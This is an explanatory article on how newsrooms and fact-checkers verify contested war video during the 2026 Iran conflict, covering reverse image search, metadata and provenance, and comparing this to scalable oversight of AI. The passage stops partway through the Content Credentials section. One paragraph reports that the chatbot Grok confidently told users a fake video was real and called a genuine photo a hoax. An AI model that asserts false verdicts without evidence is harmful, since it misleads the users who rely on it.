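# How newsrooms verify contested video, and what AI oversight can learn from it

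## What it means to verify a video

Video verification means checking whether footage shows what its caption, or the person who posted it, claims. News agencies, broadcasters, fact-checking charities and human rights groups do this every day, mostly with clips that strangers have filmed on phones and posted to social media. Much of the work relies on material anyone can look up, such as satellite images, street photographs and weather records. This practice is called open-source investigation, and investigators usually publish their steps so that others can repeat them.

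### Authentication and verification

People use "verify" for two different jobs. Authentication establishes where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it. Verification establishes whether the footage shows what someone claims it shows, and an authentic file can still fail that test.

In August 2015 an American man filmed the explosion of a hazardous goods warehouse near his home in the Chinese city of Tianjin. In 2022 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found people sharing his clip as footage of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026) reports that it was shared again in October 2024 as an Iranian missile attack on Israel. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began to strike Iran, somebody posted it on X with the caption "THIS IS TEL AVIV. THANK YOU IRAN!", according to *These videos don’t show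 US strikes in Iran* (Weyand, 2026), published by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. People later shared it as an American airstrike on the Iranian city of Bushehr, according to Full Fact's *Old clip of warehouse explosion in China shared as US airstrike*. A test for tampering or AI generation would not have caught any of these false claims, because the video itself was genuine.

With the Tianjin clip, the two jobs overlap somewhat, since tracing the file back to China also shows that the caption is false. They are easier to tell apart in an example from *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a report from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A photograph shows part of a missile on the grounds of a school. Even if an investigator establishes that a camera took the picture and that nobody has doctored it, it remains unclear whether the metal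 comes from an Iranian missile and whether it fell on that school on the day in question. New York Times reporters confirmed the fragment's origin by talking to experts, which they could not have done by inspecting the file. Chen, one of the report's co-authors, adds in a companion note that a photograph can carry accurate information about when and where it was taken and still not support the claim beside it.

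The photograph appears to be the one in *A missile fragment in a schoolyard* (Shaar-Yashuv, 2026), where the caption places the school in a West Bank settlement. The Princeton report places it in Israel. Slips like this are easy to make, even for people writing about verification, and they are one reason investigators treat location as a separate question.

Journalists can sometimes identify an object in an image without being able to confirm where it was found. After the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in the first days of the war, Iranian state media posted photographs of missile remnants. OSMP's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran*, a note from an online archive of munitions images, describes the New York Times's analysis of them. The markings included serial numbers consistent with the way the US Department of Defense labels its weapons, but the newspaper could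 not confirm where the pieces had been recovered. Saying "this missile hit this school" makes one claim about the missile and another about the place, and the photographs supported only the first. The newspaper had to use other evidence for the place, including a video of a Tomahawk missile striking another building in the same compound.

Technical proof of a file's origin is only part of verification. Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, can show which camera took a picture and what happened to the file afterwards, but not whose missile is lying in a schoolyard in that picture.

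### The five questions

Investigators usually break verification into five questions. First Draft, a former non-profit that trained journalists in this work, taught these questions under the headings provenance, source, date, location and motivation. *Image, Tell me your story!* (2024), a research paper on automated image checking, credits the framework to a 2020 guide by Urbani that summarized years of newsroom practice.

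| Question | First Draft's heading | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the original? | Provenance | Tracing the earliest copy online, with help from the data inside the file |
| Who made it? | Source | Tracing the uploader and talking to the person who filmed |
| When did they film it? | Date | Chronolocation: shadows, weather, season and other datable details |
| Where did they film it? | Location | Geolocation: matching the scene to maps, satellite images and other pictures |
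| Why did they film it? | Motivation | The filmer's own account and posting history, which editors weigh when they reach a verdict |

The first question comes first because its answer can end the inquiry at once. In March 2026, people shared a video of a huge fireball, claiming it showed an attack on the US embassy in Saudi Arabia. Full Fact found that the video had been online since at least 6 February, three weeks before the war began, so nobody needed to study the shadows to show that the claim was false.

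More often, some answers are more certain than others. First Draft warned trainees that they might be completely certain they had the original video but only 60% certain when and where it was filmed. Its *Visual Verification Guide* (2017) therefore grades each answer in traffic-light colours instead of yes or no. On date, one entry describes a team that has questioned the source and found the answers consistent with weather reports, the device and the source's online footprint. On motivation, another describes an uploader whose real name leads to an activist organisation, with nothing more to explain why this person filmed this event. That link is worth knowing about, but it does not make the footage false, because activists film real events and are often the only people there.

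The five questions do not include whether a video was generated by AI. The list dates from a time when investigators could assume that a video came from a camera, and a fully synthetic clip has no true answer to "where" or "when". In practice, investigators now check for AI generation as part of the first question, which covers both whether the video is the original and whether it is a recording at all.

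### Three kinds of false video

False videos are miscaptioned, altered or fully synthetic. Journalists from European public broadcasters recorded in the EBU's *AI on the frontlines* that all three kinds went viral within the first five days of the 2026 Iran war.

Miscaptioned footage is genuine footage with a false time, place or event attached. For example, high-profile accounts shared a clip as the aftermath of a drone attack on the US embassy in Riyadh, but it showed an earlier car accident in the same city. An investigator who checked only the location would have accepted the false caption.

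Altered footage is a real recording that someone has changed. The official account of Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, posted a 72-second video in which he appeared to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak. The verification team of the Spanish broadcaster RTVE found that the pictures were real and the voice AI-generated, with errors in the lip movements. Confirming who posted a video is therefore not enough to verify it, since this one came from Netanyahu's own account and still showed something that did not happen.

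Fully synthetic footage is generated by AI and does not record a real event. One such clip showed a rocket hitting Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper and causing a massive explosion. Bram Vandendriessche of the Belgian broadcaster VRT judged that a slightly older AI model had made it, because the debris and smoke looked like a cartoon. Real videos of smoke near the tower were circulating at the same time, which added to the confusion.

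The three kinds matter because each leaves an investigator with different evidence to find. A miscaptioned clip has an earlier copy, which is proof that anyone can inspect. Altered footage also has an original, and comparing the two shows what changed. A synthetic clip may have no original at all. If a reverse image search (a search with a picture instead of words) finds no earlier copy, the clip may be fake, or it may be the new eyewitness footage the newsroom hopes for.

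Some cases do not fit a single category. BBC Verify, the BBC's verification team, examined a satellite picture that a state-linked Iranian newspaper had posted as evidence of extensive damage to the US Navy's Fifth Fleet headquarters in Bahrain. Google's detector found the company's invisible watermark, SynthID, which meant that someone had generated or edited the picture with a Google AI tool. Three vehicles stood in exactly the same spots as in a genuine satellite image from February 2025, supposedly taken a year earlier, so the maker had apparently worked from that image. That puts the picture somewhere between altered and synthetic. But Iran really had struck the base, and the team had verified several videos of it. A fake picture can illustrate a real event, so proving it fake does not establish what happened.

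Fakes can also be classified by purpose. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between impersonating a person, fabricating an event, and putting true footage in a distorted context. It attributes many failures of detection software in real-world use to treating all of these as one problem with one answer. The warning matters even more for newsrooms, because the most common kind of false war video may contain no AI at all.

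### How the practice arose

The practice grew out of the Arab Spring, the wave of protests across the Middle East and North Africa that began at the end of 2010. Footage from ordinary people first became central to breaking news then, according to *Can you trust that clip?*, The Media Copilot's interview with James Law, editor-in-chief of the agency Storyful. Foreign correspondents often could not reach the events, but people with phones were already there. Editors in London or New York had to decide within hours whether to broadcast a clip from an uploader they had never met.

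Mark Little, a former correspondent for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, founded Storyful in Dublin in 2010 to find, check and license social media footage for newsrooms. Its routine still consists of checking a video's date, location and source, and its staff insist on getting the raw file from the person who filmed it.

Bellingcat came from outside journalism. Its founder, Eliot Higgins, was a British blogger who had taught himself to identify weapons in videos from the Syrian war. He launched the site in July 2014, days before a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine. Volunteers matched photographs and videos of a missile launcher to particular roads and buildings, traced its route, and linked it to a Russian military brigade. An official Dutch-led inquiry later named the same brigade. Bellingcat had little reputation at the time, but readers didn't have to rely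 on it because they could retrace the argument picture by picture.

Large news organisations then built their own verification desks. The New York Times set up a visual investigations team in 2017, led by Malachy Browne, who had worked at Storyful, and the BBC launched BBC Verify in 2023.

All of these groups checked doubtful clips against other things, such as a website, a public record or a voice on the phone, and relied on those being hard to fake, though they seldom had to say so. Schellmann and colleagues argue that this difficulty kept the idea of an authoritative source stable in practice, and that it is now disappearing. If the website and the voice can also be synthetic, a reporter must verify them before using them to verify anything else. The argument is sound for references that arrive over the same channels as the clip, but weaker for records that nobody in the dispute controls.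 The Bahrain picture, for example, was a fake satellite image, and a real one that was publicly available and a year old helped to expose it.

### The present scale

Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), a comment piece of 5 October, reports that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. The figure measures how much of the team's effort AI fakery takes up. It is not a share of videos, because Full Fact checks speeches, statistics and text posts as well as pictures. It is also not a share of what circulates online, because fact-checkers pick the claims that look most worth checking.

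*AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech* (Copeland, BBC, March 2026) gives the fullest account of a single event. It reports that AI-made videos and satellite images of the war had together drawn hundreds of millions of views. One fake, of missiles striking Tel Aviv, appeared in more than 300 posts. Another, of the Burj Khalifa in flames, was viewed tens of millions of times. Shayan Sardarizadeh, who debunks such material for BBC Verify, said on 4 March that the war might already hold the record for viral AI fakes in a conflict. Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) suggests that the conflict may be the first in which generative AI played a key part in the information war.

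Money explains part of the surge. X pays some users for the attention their posts attract, and the company's head of product said that 99% of the accounts spreading these videos were trying to exploit the scheme. Timothy Graham, a digital media researcher in Australia, told BBC Verify that viral AI content is "basically a money printer", but he estimates that X pays only $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. At that rate, even 30 million qualifying views would bring in $240 to $360. That is too little to support a professional video crew, but it may be enough for someone who can make one clip after another in minutes.

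Old footage still accounts for more false videos than AI does. In the first two weeks of the war, Full Fact identified at least 15 miscaptioned videos and eight AI-generated images. It published fact checks on 17 of the most viral posts. Nine were about real footage of something else, including a fire in Glasgow and a Russian attack on Kyiv, and only one was about a digitally created video. The sample is small and covers only clips that reached British users. But a newsroom that bought detection software and stopped doing reverse image searches would have missed most of the false videos on that list.

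It is harder to say how much harm the AI-made part does. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, examined 112 AI-made or AI-altered items from January 2025 to March 2026. The researchers judged that 46 had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to real consequences, such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health. The other 66 had little or none. The study assessed potential rather than actual harm, and the researchers call their selection a snapshot.

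Few people feel well equipped to verify video. In a YouGov poll of UK adults for Full Fact (2026), 3% said they found it very easy to tell a genuine video from an AI-generated one. The poll measured confidence rather than skill, and the other 97% may be right about how hard the task is.

### How much a finding is worth

Verification seldom ends in proof, so investigators need some way to say how far a finding should move them. The likelihood ratio is the standard tool. It is the probability of the finding if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if a named alternative is true:

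likelihood ratio = P(finding, if explanation A is true) ÷ P(finding, if explanation B is true)

A hypothetical detector, a program that estimates whether AI made a clip, flags 80 of every 100 AI-made clips and mistakenly flags 10 of every 100 genuine ones. It therefore flags AI-made clips at 8 times the rate of genuine ones (80 ÷ 10 = 8).

The 8 to 1 ratio multiplies the odds the investigator had before the flag, so it is not itself the odds that the clip is fake. If a quarter of the clips that reach the desk are AI-made, the odds start at 1 to 3 and the flag raises them to 8 to 3, or about 73%. If only one clip in a hundred is AI-made, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 8 to 99, or about 7%, so the flag is probably a false alarm.

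This may explain why reporters complained to Schellmann and colleagues that a 70% confidence rating from a detector was no use to them. They wanted to be told whether a video was real or not. That answer is often unavailable, but they had a point about the number. Unless the software's maker explains how often it flags genuine clips, and what mix of genuine and fake clips the 70% assumes, nobody can work out how much the rating should change their mind.

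The choice of alternative matters just as much. Suppose the hypothetical detector raises no flag on the Tianjin clip. If the footage is genuine, that result has a 90% probability whether the clip shows Tel Aviv or Tianjin. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the result doesn't help determine which city the clip shows.

A check can also provide strong evidence that an image is fake but only weak evidence that it is real. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes a fake photograph of the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support that went viral in July 2026. Detection tools caught it by an invisible watermark, which is strong evidence of a fake because a camera would almost never produce one. Days later the senator's office released an authentic photograph. Some tools found no trace of AI, others reported a low probability of it, and none could prove the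 picture real. A missing watermark is weaker evidence because fakes can lack one too. If half of all fakes carry a readable watermark, for example, its absence is only twice as probable for a genuine picture as for a fake. This uncertainty leaves room for the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine footage as AI-made.

### Scalable oversight

Researchers in AI safety face a similar problem, called scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems when their work is too difficult or too extensive for people to check easily. An AI system may write more code in a day than its users can read in a month, or answer a question that its users could not have answered themselves. Somebody still has to decide whether to rely on the result. That reviewer has to check enough of the work to supervise the system, but redoing all of it would remove the benefit of using the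 system.

Verification desks have faced a version of this problem for some fifteen years. They cannot watch the original event. They receive far more material than they can examine, from people whose honesty they cannot assume, and they must reach a verdict by a deadline and answer for it in public. Under these constraints, they have developed routines that do not require trusting the source and have built up a long public record of what goes wrong.

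During the Iran war, X users asked Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, whether the viral video of missiles over Tel Aviv was real, and BBC Verify saw many cases in which Grok wrongly insisted that it was. Grok also made the opposite mistake. In a case that EBU describes, Montserrat Rigall of RTVE found that Grok had told users for hours that a genuine photograph of the destroyed school in Minab was an old picture, and had called the media reports a hoax. Users who relied on Grok's word had no protection against either mistake. A verification desk would have asked for an earlier copy of the photograph to show that it was old. The accounts whose messages Grok accepted had offered no evidence.

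It is uncertain how far these habits carry over to AI oversight. Newsrooms can check a street in a video against satellite images that neither side of the dispute controls. Much of what an AI system produces, such as a legal argument or a plan for an experiment, has no comparable independent record to check it against.

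## Finding the earliest copy and the person who filmed it

Investigators first check whether a clip is the original. They work backwards from the post that reached the newsroom, through earlier copies, to the first post they can find and then to the person who filmed the clip. If the footage is recycled, the search often ends within minutes, when they find an older copy. If they find no older copy, they trace the clip all the way to the uploader.

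### Saving the clip and choosing frames

The first step is to save the video and the page around it, because posts disappear. Bellingcat's *Advanced Guide on Verifying Video Content* shows how to trace a YouTube video of a military convoy. When the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) republished the guide, it noted that the video was no longer on YouTube. The caption needs saving too, because it is the claim being checked and the poster can delete or reword it.

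*Fact-Check Dispatch*, a digest from Eurovision News Spotlight, a verification network of public broadcasters, puts the best time for finding eyewitness video at roughly the first 30 minutes of a breaking story. After that, old clips relabelled as footage of the new event flood the platforms. The digest dates from June 2025, during an earlier round of fighting between Israel and Iran, and described the window as already shrinking.

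The next step is to choose keyframes, the stills used to search for the video. When Bellingcat wrote its guide, no free tool could search with a whole clip, and the fact-checkers who worked on the 2026 Iran war were still searching with individual frames. They take screenshots or use the thumbnails that a platform makes for each upload. Bellingcat recommends frames from the very beginning of the clip or from its key moments. A frame that shows a skyline or a shop sign is usually better than one full of smoke, which looks much the same everywhere.

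Checking a compilation requires searching with at least one frame from each scene. In October 2026 people shared a video of supposed American strikes on Iran, and Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026) reports that it mixed clips from Lebanon and Gaza with fakes. Weyand describes a more misleading compilation from March, with four clips of attacks on Iranian bases. Three showed signs of AI generation, but Iranian state television had broadcast the fourth after an Israeli strike in June 2025. Anyone who searched with a frame from only that clip would have found a genuine broadcast and might have accepted the other three as genuine too.

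### How reverse image search works

Reverse image search engines compare photographs indirectly. TinEye, one of the oldest, reduces a picture to a compact "fingerprint" and compares it with the fingerprints of all the pictures in its index, which it builds by crawling the web. It ignores file names and metadata.

The average hash is one of the simplest fingerprints. The computer divides the picture into an 8-by-8 grid and measures the brightness of each square. It writes 1 for a square brighter than the picture's average and 0 for a darker one, which gives a string of 64 digits. To compare two pictures, it counts the positions at which their strings differ. A slightly compressed copy may differ from the original at two or three positions, while two unrelated pictures differ, on average, at about 32 of the 64.

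Suppose a fireball lights up the left quarter of a night scene, so that every row of the grid reads 11000000. In a mirrored copy, every row reads 00000011. Each row differs at four of its eight positions, or 32 of 64 in total, which makes the copy as far from the original as an unrelated picture would be by this measure. Cropping or zooming does similar damage, because it moves the fireball into other squares and pushes part of the scene out of the frame. A logo or a false timestamp covers some squares. Recolouring is less predictable, because a fingerprint based on brightness alone survives a change to black and white, but one that uses colour may not. Heavy compression destroys the fine detail that more elaborate fingerprints depend on.

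Some people alter footage before recycling it. Bellingcat's guide gives the example of security-camera footage from the 2011 bombing at Moscow's Domodedovo airport, which fakers passed off as footage of later attacks on the Brussels and Istanbul airports. They zoomed in, removed the colour and added new timestamps. Mirroring is the easiest alteration to spot by eye, because any writing in the picture runs backwards. The investigator can flip the frame back before searching.

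Engineers have made fingerprints much more resistant to editing, mainly by training neural networks on edited copies until an original and its edits produce nearly the same numbers. *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues, 2022) analyses the best entries in a contest with 200 participants. Entrants had the most trouble with severe crops and with pictures hidden inside unrelated pictures, especially when someone had also altered pixels locally.

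*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) gives more recent figures. The researchers altered images in many ways and looked them up in a collection of just under 100,000. Even though this collection was far smaller than the web, the best method found only 75.5% of the altered copies, at a setting that allowed one false match in every ten million comparisons. The figure is only a rough guide, because the pictures were largely product photographs and the researchers did not test the commercial search engines that journalists use.

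The strict setting limits false matches. The expected number in one search is the false-match rate multiplied by the number of pictures in the index. At a rate of one in ten million, searching 100,000 pictures produces 0.01 false matches on average, or one in every hundred searches. Searching a billion pictures would produce an average of 100 false matches each time. Engineers can reduce these errors by requiring a closer match, but they then miss more edited copies.

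Search engines can also miss copies when the index is very large. An engine can't compare a query with billions of fingerprints one at a time, so it sorts them into groups beforehand and searches only the most likely ones. Editing a picture changes its fingerprint slightly, and according to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), that is sometimes enough to put the copy in a different group from its original, so the engine never compares the two.

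### Why investigators use several engines

Citizen Evidence Lab's *How to* (2020), a guide from Amnesty International's digital investigators, tells researchers not to stop at Google and lists Yandex, Bing, TinEye and Baidu as the main alternatives. The engines crawl different parts of the web and match images differently. TinEye looks for copies of the same picture, including cropped or edited ones, and doesn't typically return different pictures of the same subject. Google says its Lens tool ranks pictures by similarity and relevance, partly using the words on the pages where they appear. Lens can therefore find another view of the same street, which may be useful, but a high-ranking result isn't necessarily the source.

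Reverse image search engines all miss much of social media, where most eyewitness video first appears. TinEye doesn't typically index pictures from Facebook, Instagram or Twitter, since most social media sites prohibit it. *The Indicator Guide to building your own reverse image search engine* (Jhaveri, 2026) suggests that investigators collect the pictures themselves and run a private search over them. Jhaveri, a reporter with the BBC's Eye Investigations team, has done this with images from Russian social media to identify soldiers fighting in Ukraine. The method works when the investigator already knows roughly where to look.

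### Following the hits to the first post

The investigator sorts the search hits by date and opens the oldest. TinEye offers an "oldest" order, but TinEye's *Can I sort my results?* explains that it refers to the day the crawler found the picture, which may be long after somebody published it. A crawl date from 2019 therefore proves that the picture existed by 2019, but a picture first crawled last week could be much older.

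Tracing the convoy video in Bellingcat's guide took several steps. Action Tube, a YouTube channel that reposts other people's footage, had posted it as military equipment in Lithuania, without a source or filming date. An Amnesty tool gave the exact upload time and four thumbnails to search with. None of the thumbnails led directly to the source video, but one led to other YouTube pages. Google's saved copies of those pages showed the source video among the suggestions, and one copy gave its title. A search for that title found six uploads, the oldest from 18 June 2017, one day before Action Tube's.

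The account behind that upload was in the name of Major Anthony Clas. A search for the name turned up articles on the US Army's website about NATO activities, so he was probably a communications officer with good reason to have the footage. The tracing supported the claim that the convoy was recent and in Lithuania.

A near match can be worth following even when it isn't a copy. In June 2025 Maria Flannery of Eurovision News Spotlight examined a TikTok video with on-screen text calling it the largest Iranian attack on Israel in history. Google Lens returned many recent posts of the same video and one similar thumbnail, from a CNN page about the 2003 Iraq war whose video player no longer worked. Flannery searched news archives by hand and found footage of the bombardment of Baghdad on the ITN Archive's YouTube channel, with the same buildings and night lighting. The shocked voices on the TikTok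 version were probably added later, since a professional crew had filmed the original.

The account that posted the first copy deserves as much attention as the copy itself. In the PolitiFact guide *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, Tuquero (2026) warns that many accounts spreading false war footage have blue check marks and the words "Iran" or "news" in their names. Tal Hagin, an analyst in Israel who catalogues such posts, told PolitiFact that he had seen accounts change identity to suit the latest crisis. An account's older posts are therefore more informative than its name. An account that posted from another continent a week ago, or has never posted anything original, is unlikely to belong to the person who filmed the video.

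### Contacting the uploader

Bellingcat says some videos are nearly impossible to verify without the original file, and The Media Copilot reports that Storyful insists on receiving it. A file straight from the phone can hold information that a copy downloaded from a platform has lost. Asking for the original also tests whether the person filmed the video, because someone who copied the clip has only the copy to send.

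Investigators can make the test harder to pass by asking the uploader for other shots taken around the same time. People who film something frightening seldom record only the clip that goes viral. They may also have a picture from the same window an hour earlier, or a second clip from the stairs. An uploader can also generate extra shots with AI, so having them no longer proves much by itself. But every extra shot has to agree with the others on the view, the weather and the damage, which gives the investigator more places to find a contradiction.

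Real witnesses sometimes fail the test too. They lose phones, delete files to free up space, or stop answering because forty journalists have written to them in an hour. A journalist therefore can't tell from an uploader's silence whether they filmed the video.

### What a match, or no match, is worth

Finding an older copy can rule out a claim with near certainty, because a recording that was online before an event can't show that event. In early December 2026, a video circulated that supposedly showed Americans in panic after an Iranian attack on the United States. The fact-checking site Lead Stories, in a *Fact Check* (2026) of 3 December, found that the video had been circulating since at least late August, which was enough to refute the claim regardless of what the video does show.

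The oldest copy gives only the latest possible date for the filming, which could have taken place at any time before then. An old copy can also have a false caption, just as a new one can.

Finding no earlier copy is much weaker evidence than finding one. TinEye tells users that an empty result means only that its index holds no match, and that copies may exist elsewhere. Suppose a search finds a copy from before the event for 75% of recycled clips. It would then find none for the other 25%, and none for any clip of the new event, so an empty result favours new footage over recycled footage by a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. But the search would also find no earlier copy of a clip that somebody generated with AI an hour ago, so the likelihood ratio between an eyewitness video and a new fake is 1, and an empty result doesn't help to tell them apart.

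When nearly every false video was an old one, finding no earlier copy gave a newsroom some reassurance before it ran the other checks. Now every newly generated clip passes this check, because it has no earlier copy to find.

Image search results can also mislead if they all date from after the false claim started. Bellingcat gives the example of a night video that supposedly showed Ukrainian soldiers fighting near Svitlodarsk in December 2016. The footage came from a 2012 Russian military exercise, but almost every result dated from around the time of the supposed fighting, which made the claim look sound, and no image search led to the original. One soldier in the video was laughing, which suggested to Bellingcat that the fighting might not be real. An ordinary search for the Russian words for "training exercises" and "night" brought up the 2012 video as the first result. Similarly, searching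 for the words "airport explosion" finds the source of the Domodedovo footage faster than searching with any screenshot. In both cases, the investigator has to guess what the faker typed when looking for material.

### The Tianjin explosion

In March 2026, X users passed off a clip of the 2015 warehouse explosion in Tianjin as footage of Tel Aviv. For this easy case, Tuquero's instructions are to take a screenshot, run it through Google and TinEye, and see whether anybody posted the video before February 2026, when the war began. PolitiFact set a frame from the X post beside one from a video the BBC uploaded on 14 August 2015.

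In *Decade-old video from China shared as Iran’s missile attack on Israel*, Tabassum traced the footage further for the Bangladeshi fact-checking site Dismislab. A 49-second version, posted on Facebook on 3 March 2026 with a caption about a new generation of missiles, had drawn more than 125,000 views. Several keyframes led to the BBC's YouTube upload, where the matching segment appears at 1 minute 5 seconds. The BBC video lasts 90 seconds, so from that point it can cover at most 25 seconds of the Facebook clip. Tabassum also found other YouTube videos of the explosion and BBC reports from the time describing the disaster.

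Most fact-checks stop there, and rightly, because a copy from 2015 is enough to refute the claim. But a newsroom can also look for the person who filmed the video. The BBC's *Video captures fear of China blast eyewitnesses* names him as Dan van Duren. Global News' *Video captures terrifying moments before, during, after Tianjin blast* adds that he had set up his camera to catch the Perseid meteor shower. The Perseids peak around 12 August, the date of the explosion, which is consistent with his account. In an ABC report carried by East Idaho News' *Dramatic New Video Shows Deadly Explosion That Rocked Tianjin, China* (2015), he described running down 33 levels to escape his damaged building. A newsroom offered this clip in August 2015 would have wanted these details.

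The clip still came back after all this. Chowdhury (2025) had debunked it for the Indian site BOOM in *Old Video Of Explosion In China Shared As Iran's Nuclear Attack*, published in June 2025, more than eight months before the Tel Aviv version. Repeated debunking does make the next check quicker, because the search can also turn up earlier fact-checks.

### The ship and the wave

The second case is an AI-made video of a large ship vanishing under an enormous wave. An account on X posted it on 5 October 2026 with a remark about how anyone had crossed this ocean "with medieval technology". The post gave no date or place, so an older copy could not refute it as it had refuted the Tel Aviv caption. A genuine video of a ship in a storm would still be genuine if it were six months old.

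Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) of 8 October describes how the site ran the video's thumbnail through Google Lens and found that copies had been circulating for months. One, on Instagram, dated from 14 March 2026. It carried an AI label, came from an account devoted to AI and innovation, and had a caption stating that the footage was AI-generated. Two detection programs also rated the video as probably AI-made. Lead Stories saved copies of the X post, the search results and the Instagram page, so readers can still check the evidence if the posts disappear.

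However, the clip was probably circulating before the Instagram account posted it in March, because the caption mentions that it had already drawn about 8.9 million views within a day. Lead Stories could not identify the original creator. The label therefore comes from someone who reposted the video, and people sometimes call real footage fake. It is more believable here because the account had no obvious reason to call a spectacular real video fake, and because the detectors' results matched the label.

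AI-made videos often lose their labels in this way as they spread. In June 2025 a clip circulated as the aftermath of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. Derek Bowler of Eurovision News Spotlight found a version from four days before the strikes, which its creator had described as "Big explosion in a city | ai video". When Radio-Canada's fact-checkers investigated a blurry, cropped video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, they found other copies that still showed the logo of Google's Veo generator. Tracing can expose some AI fakes without analysis of the pictures. It fails when the person who made the fake is the first to post it and includes the false claim in that post.

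### Why fact-checkers leave the page

In all of these cases the decisive evidence was outside the post. Professional fact-checkers tend to look elsewhere early. *Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) compared 10 fact-checkers from well-regarded news and fact-checking organisations with 10 history professors and 25 Stanford undergraduates. Participants thought aloud as they judged live websites, and could open any other page. The paper reports three of the six tasks.

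In one task, participants compared articles about bullying on the websites of two American paediatricians' organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, has a few hundred. In another task, participants judged a website about the minimum wage that a public relations firm working for the restaurant industry had set up, using a research institute as a front. In the last task, they had five minutes to find out who had paid for a lawsuit against California's teacher tenure rules.

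| Average result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment of the College's site, out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Time before leaving its first page, among those who left | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Judgment of the minimum-wage site, out of 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Share who found the firm behind it | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Time to name the lawsuit's backer | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |
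| Quality of that answer, out of 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Most historians and students stayed on the site and judged it by its logo, references and tidy layout. Sixty percent of the students picked the College as the more reliable source. The fact-checkers opened new tabs to see what others had written about the organisation, a habit that Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. One fact-checker spent six seconds on the minimum-wage article and three on the institute's home page, and called the institute's description of itself "profoundly not helpful". The fact-checker had established who was behind the institute a little over two minutes into the task.

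They weren't always faster. They were the slowest group on the lawsuit because they read through the search results before clicking on any and then confirmed the name in a second source. Leaving the page also takes some skill. One historian searched for the minimum-wage site but typed its name as separate words, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating.

The study is small, and the researchers acknowledge that working under time limits with an observer present is not normal. Wineburg called the participants "the opposite of a random sample" in *Stanford scholars observe 'experts'* (Stanford News, 2017). The scoring also favours the paper's recommended habit of looking beyond a site, since full marks required finding the public relations firm, which neither the minimum-wage site nor the institute's own site revealed. The gap was just as wide on the bullying task,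 which is fairer in this respect because the College states its positions openly on its own pages.

Comparing professions can't separate the effect of the habit from that of everything else fact-checkers know, such as which way publications lean, so experiments that change people's behaviour are better evidence. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, 2021) found that requiring ordinary people to search for outside evidence or review it made their judgments more accurate and less partisan. Stanford Graduate School of Education reports a randomised trial in an urban school district in which a short course built on lateral reading helped students avoid many of the same mistakes.

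The Svitlodarsk case shows a weakness in using this habit to check video. Anyone who left that post to see what others had written would have found page after page repeating the false claim. Checking other pages helps only if some of them got their information from a different source.

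## Reading the file: metadata, Content Credentials and watermarks

When an uploader sends the original file, investigators can read the metadata the camera stored with the footage. Some cameras now digitally sign this metadata so that later changes can be detected, and several AI companies put hidden watermarks in whatever their tools generate. These records help investigators authenticate a video, but are much less useful for checking whether its caption is true.

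### What a video file records

Phones usually save video as an MP4 or MOV file. Besides pictures and sound, the file holds metadata, a set of labelled fields describing the recording. Some fields give technical details, such as the length, resolution, frame rate and compression method. Others give the time of creation and, on many phones, the make and model, the software version and the coordinates of the location. Editing programs often leave their names in the file. Photographs carry similar fields in a format called Exif.

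The time field is easy to misread. MP4 files normally store the time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so a clip filmed in Tehran at 8:10 a.m. should read 04:40, because Iran is three and a half hours ahead. A reporter who forgets this may conclude the clip is older than the strike it shows. Some devices write local time instead, and a program that trims or converts a clip may replace the time of filming with the time of export.

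Investigators compare the metadata fields with each other and with what the uploader says. If someone says they filmed on an iPhone but the metadata lists an Android phone, they need to explain the mismatch. An editing program's name in the metadata is less suspicious, since people trim clips before sending them.

Anyone can rewrite these fields with free software. Nothing else in the file depends on them, so the change leaves no inconsistency behind. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) call such metadata "non-secure" for this reason. Someone who reposts an old clip may forget that the file still carries a date from 2019, but someone who plans a deception can enter a date that fits the false claim. A date that contradicts the claim is therefore much more useful to an investigator than one that matches it.

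Newsrooms often can't see a video's original metadata. Social platforms convert uploads to their own formats and generally discard the metadata, so any metadata in the copy a reporter downloads describes the conversion rather than the filming. Many messaging apps do the same to a clip sent as a video, but leave the file unchanged if the sender attaches it as a document. Reporters can ask for the clip as a document, which takes the uploader very little effort.

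### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials are signed metadata. Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, joined forces in 2021 to develop the standard, and their Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains it. A camera, an editing program or an AI generator can all produce a credential. The coalition's own explanation, C2PA (2025), describes the parts, which the device or program puts together in three steps:

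1. It writes statements about the file, called assertions. One lists actions such as "created" or "edited". Others can give the device, the time, the place or the AI tool involved.
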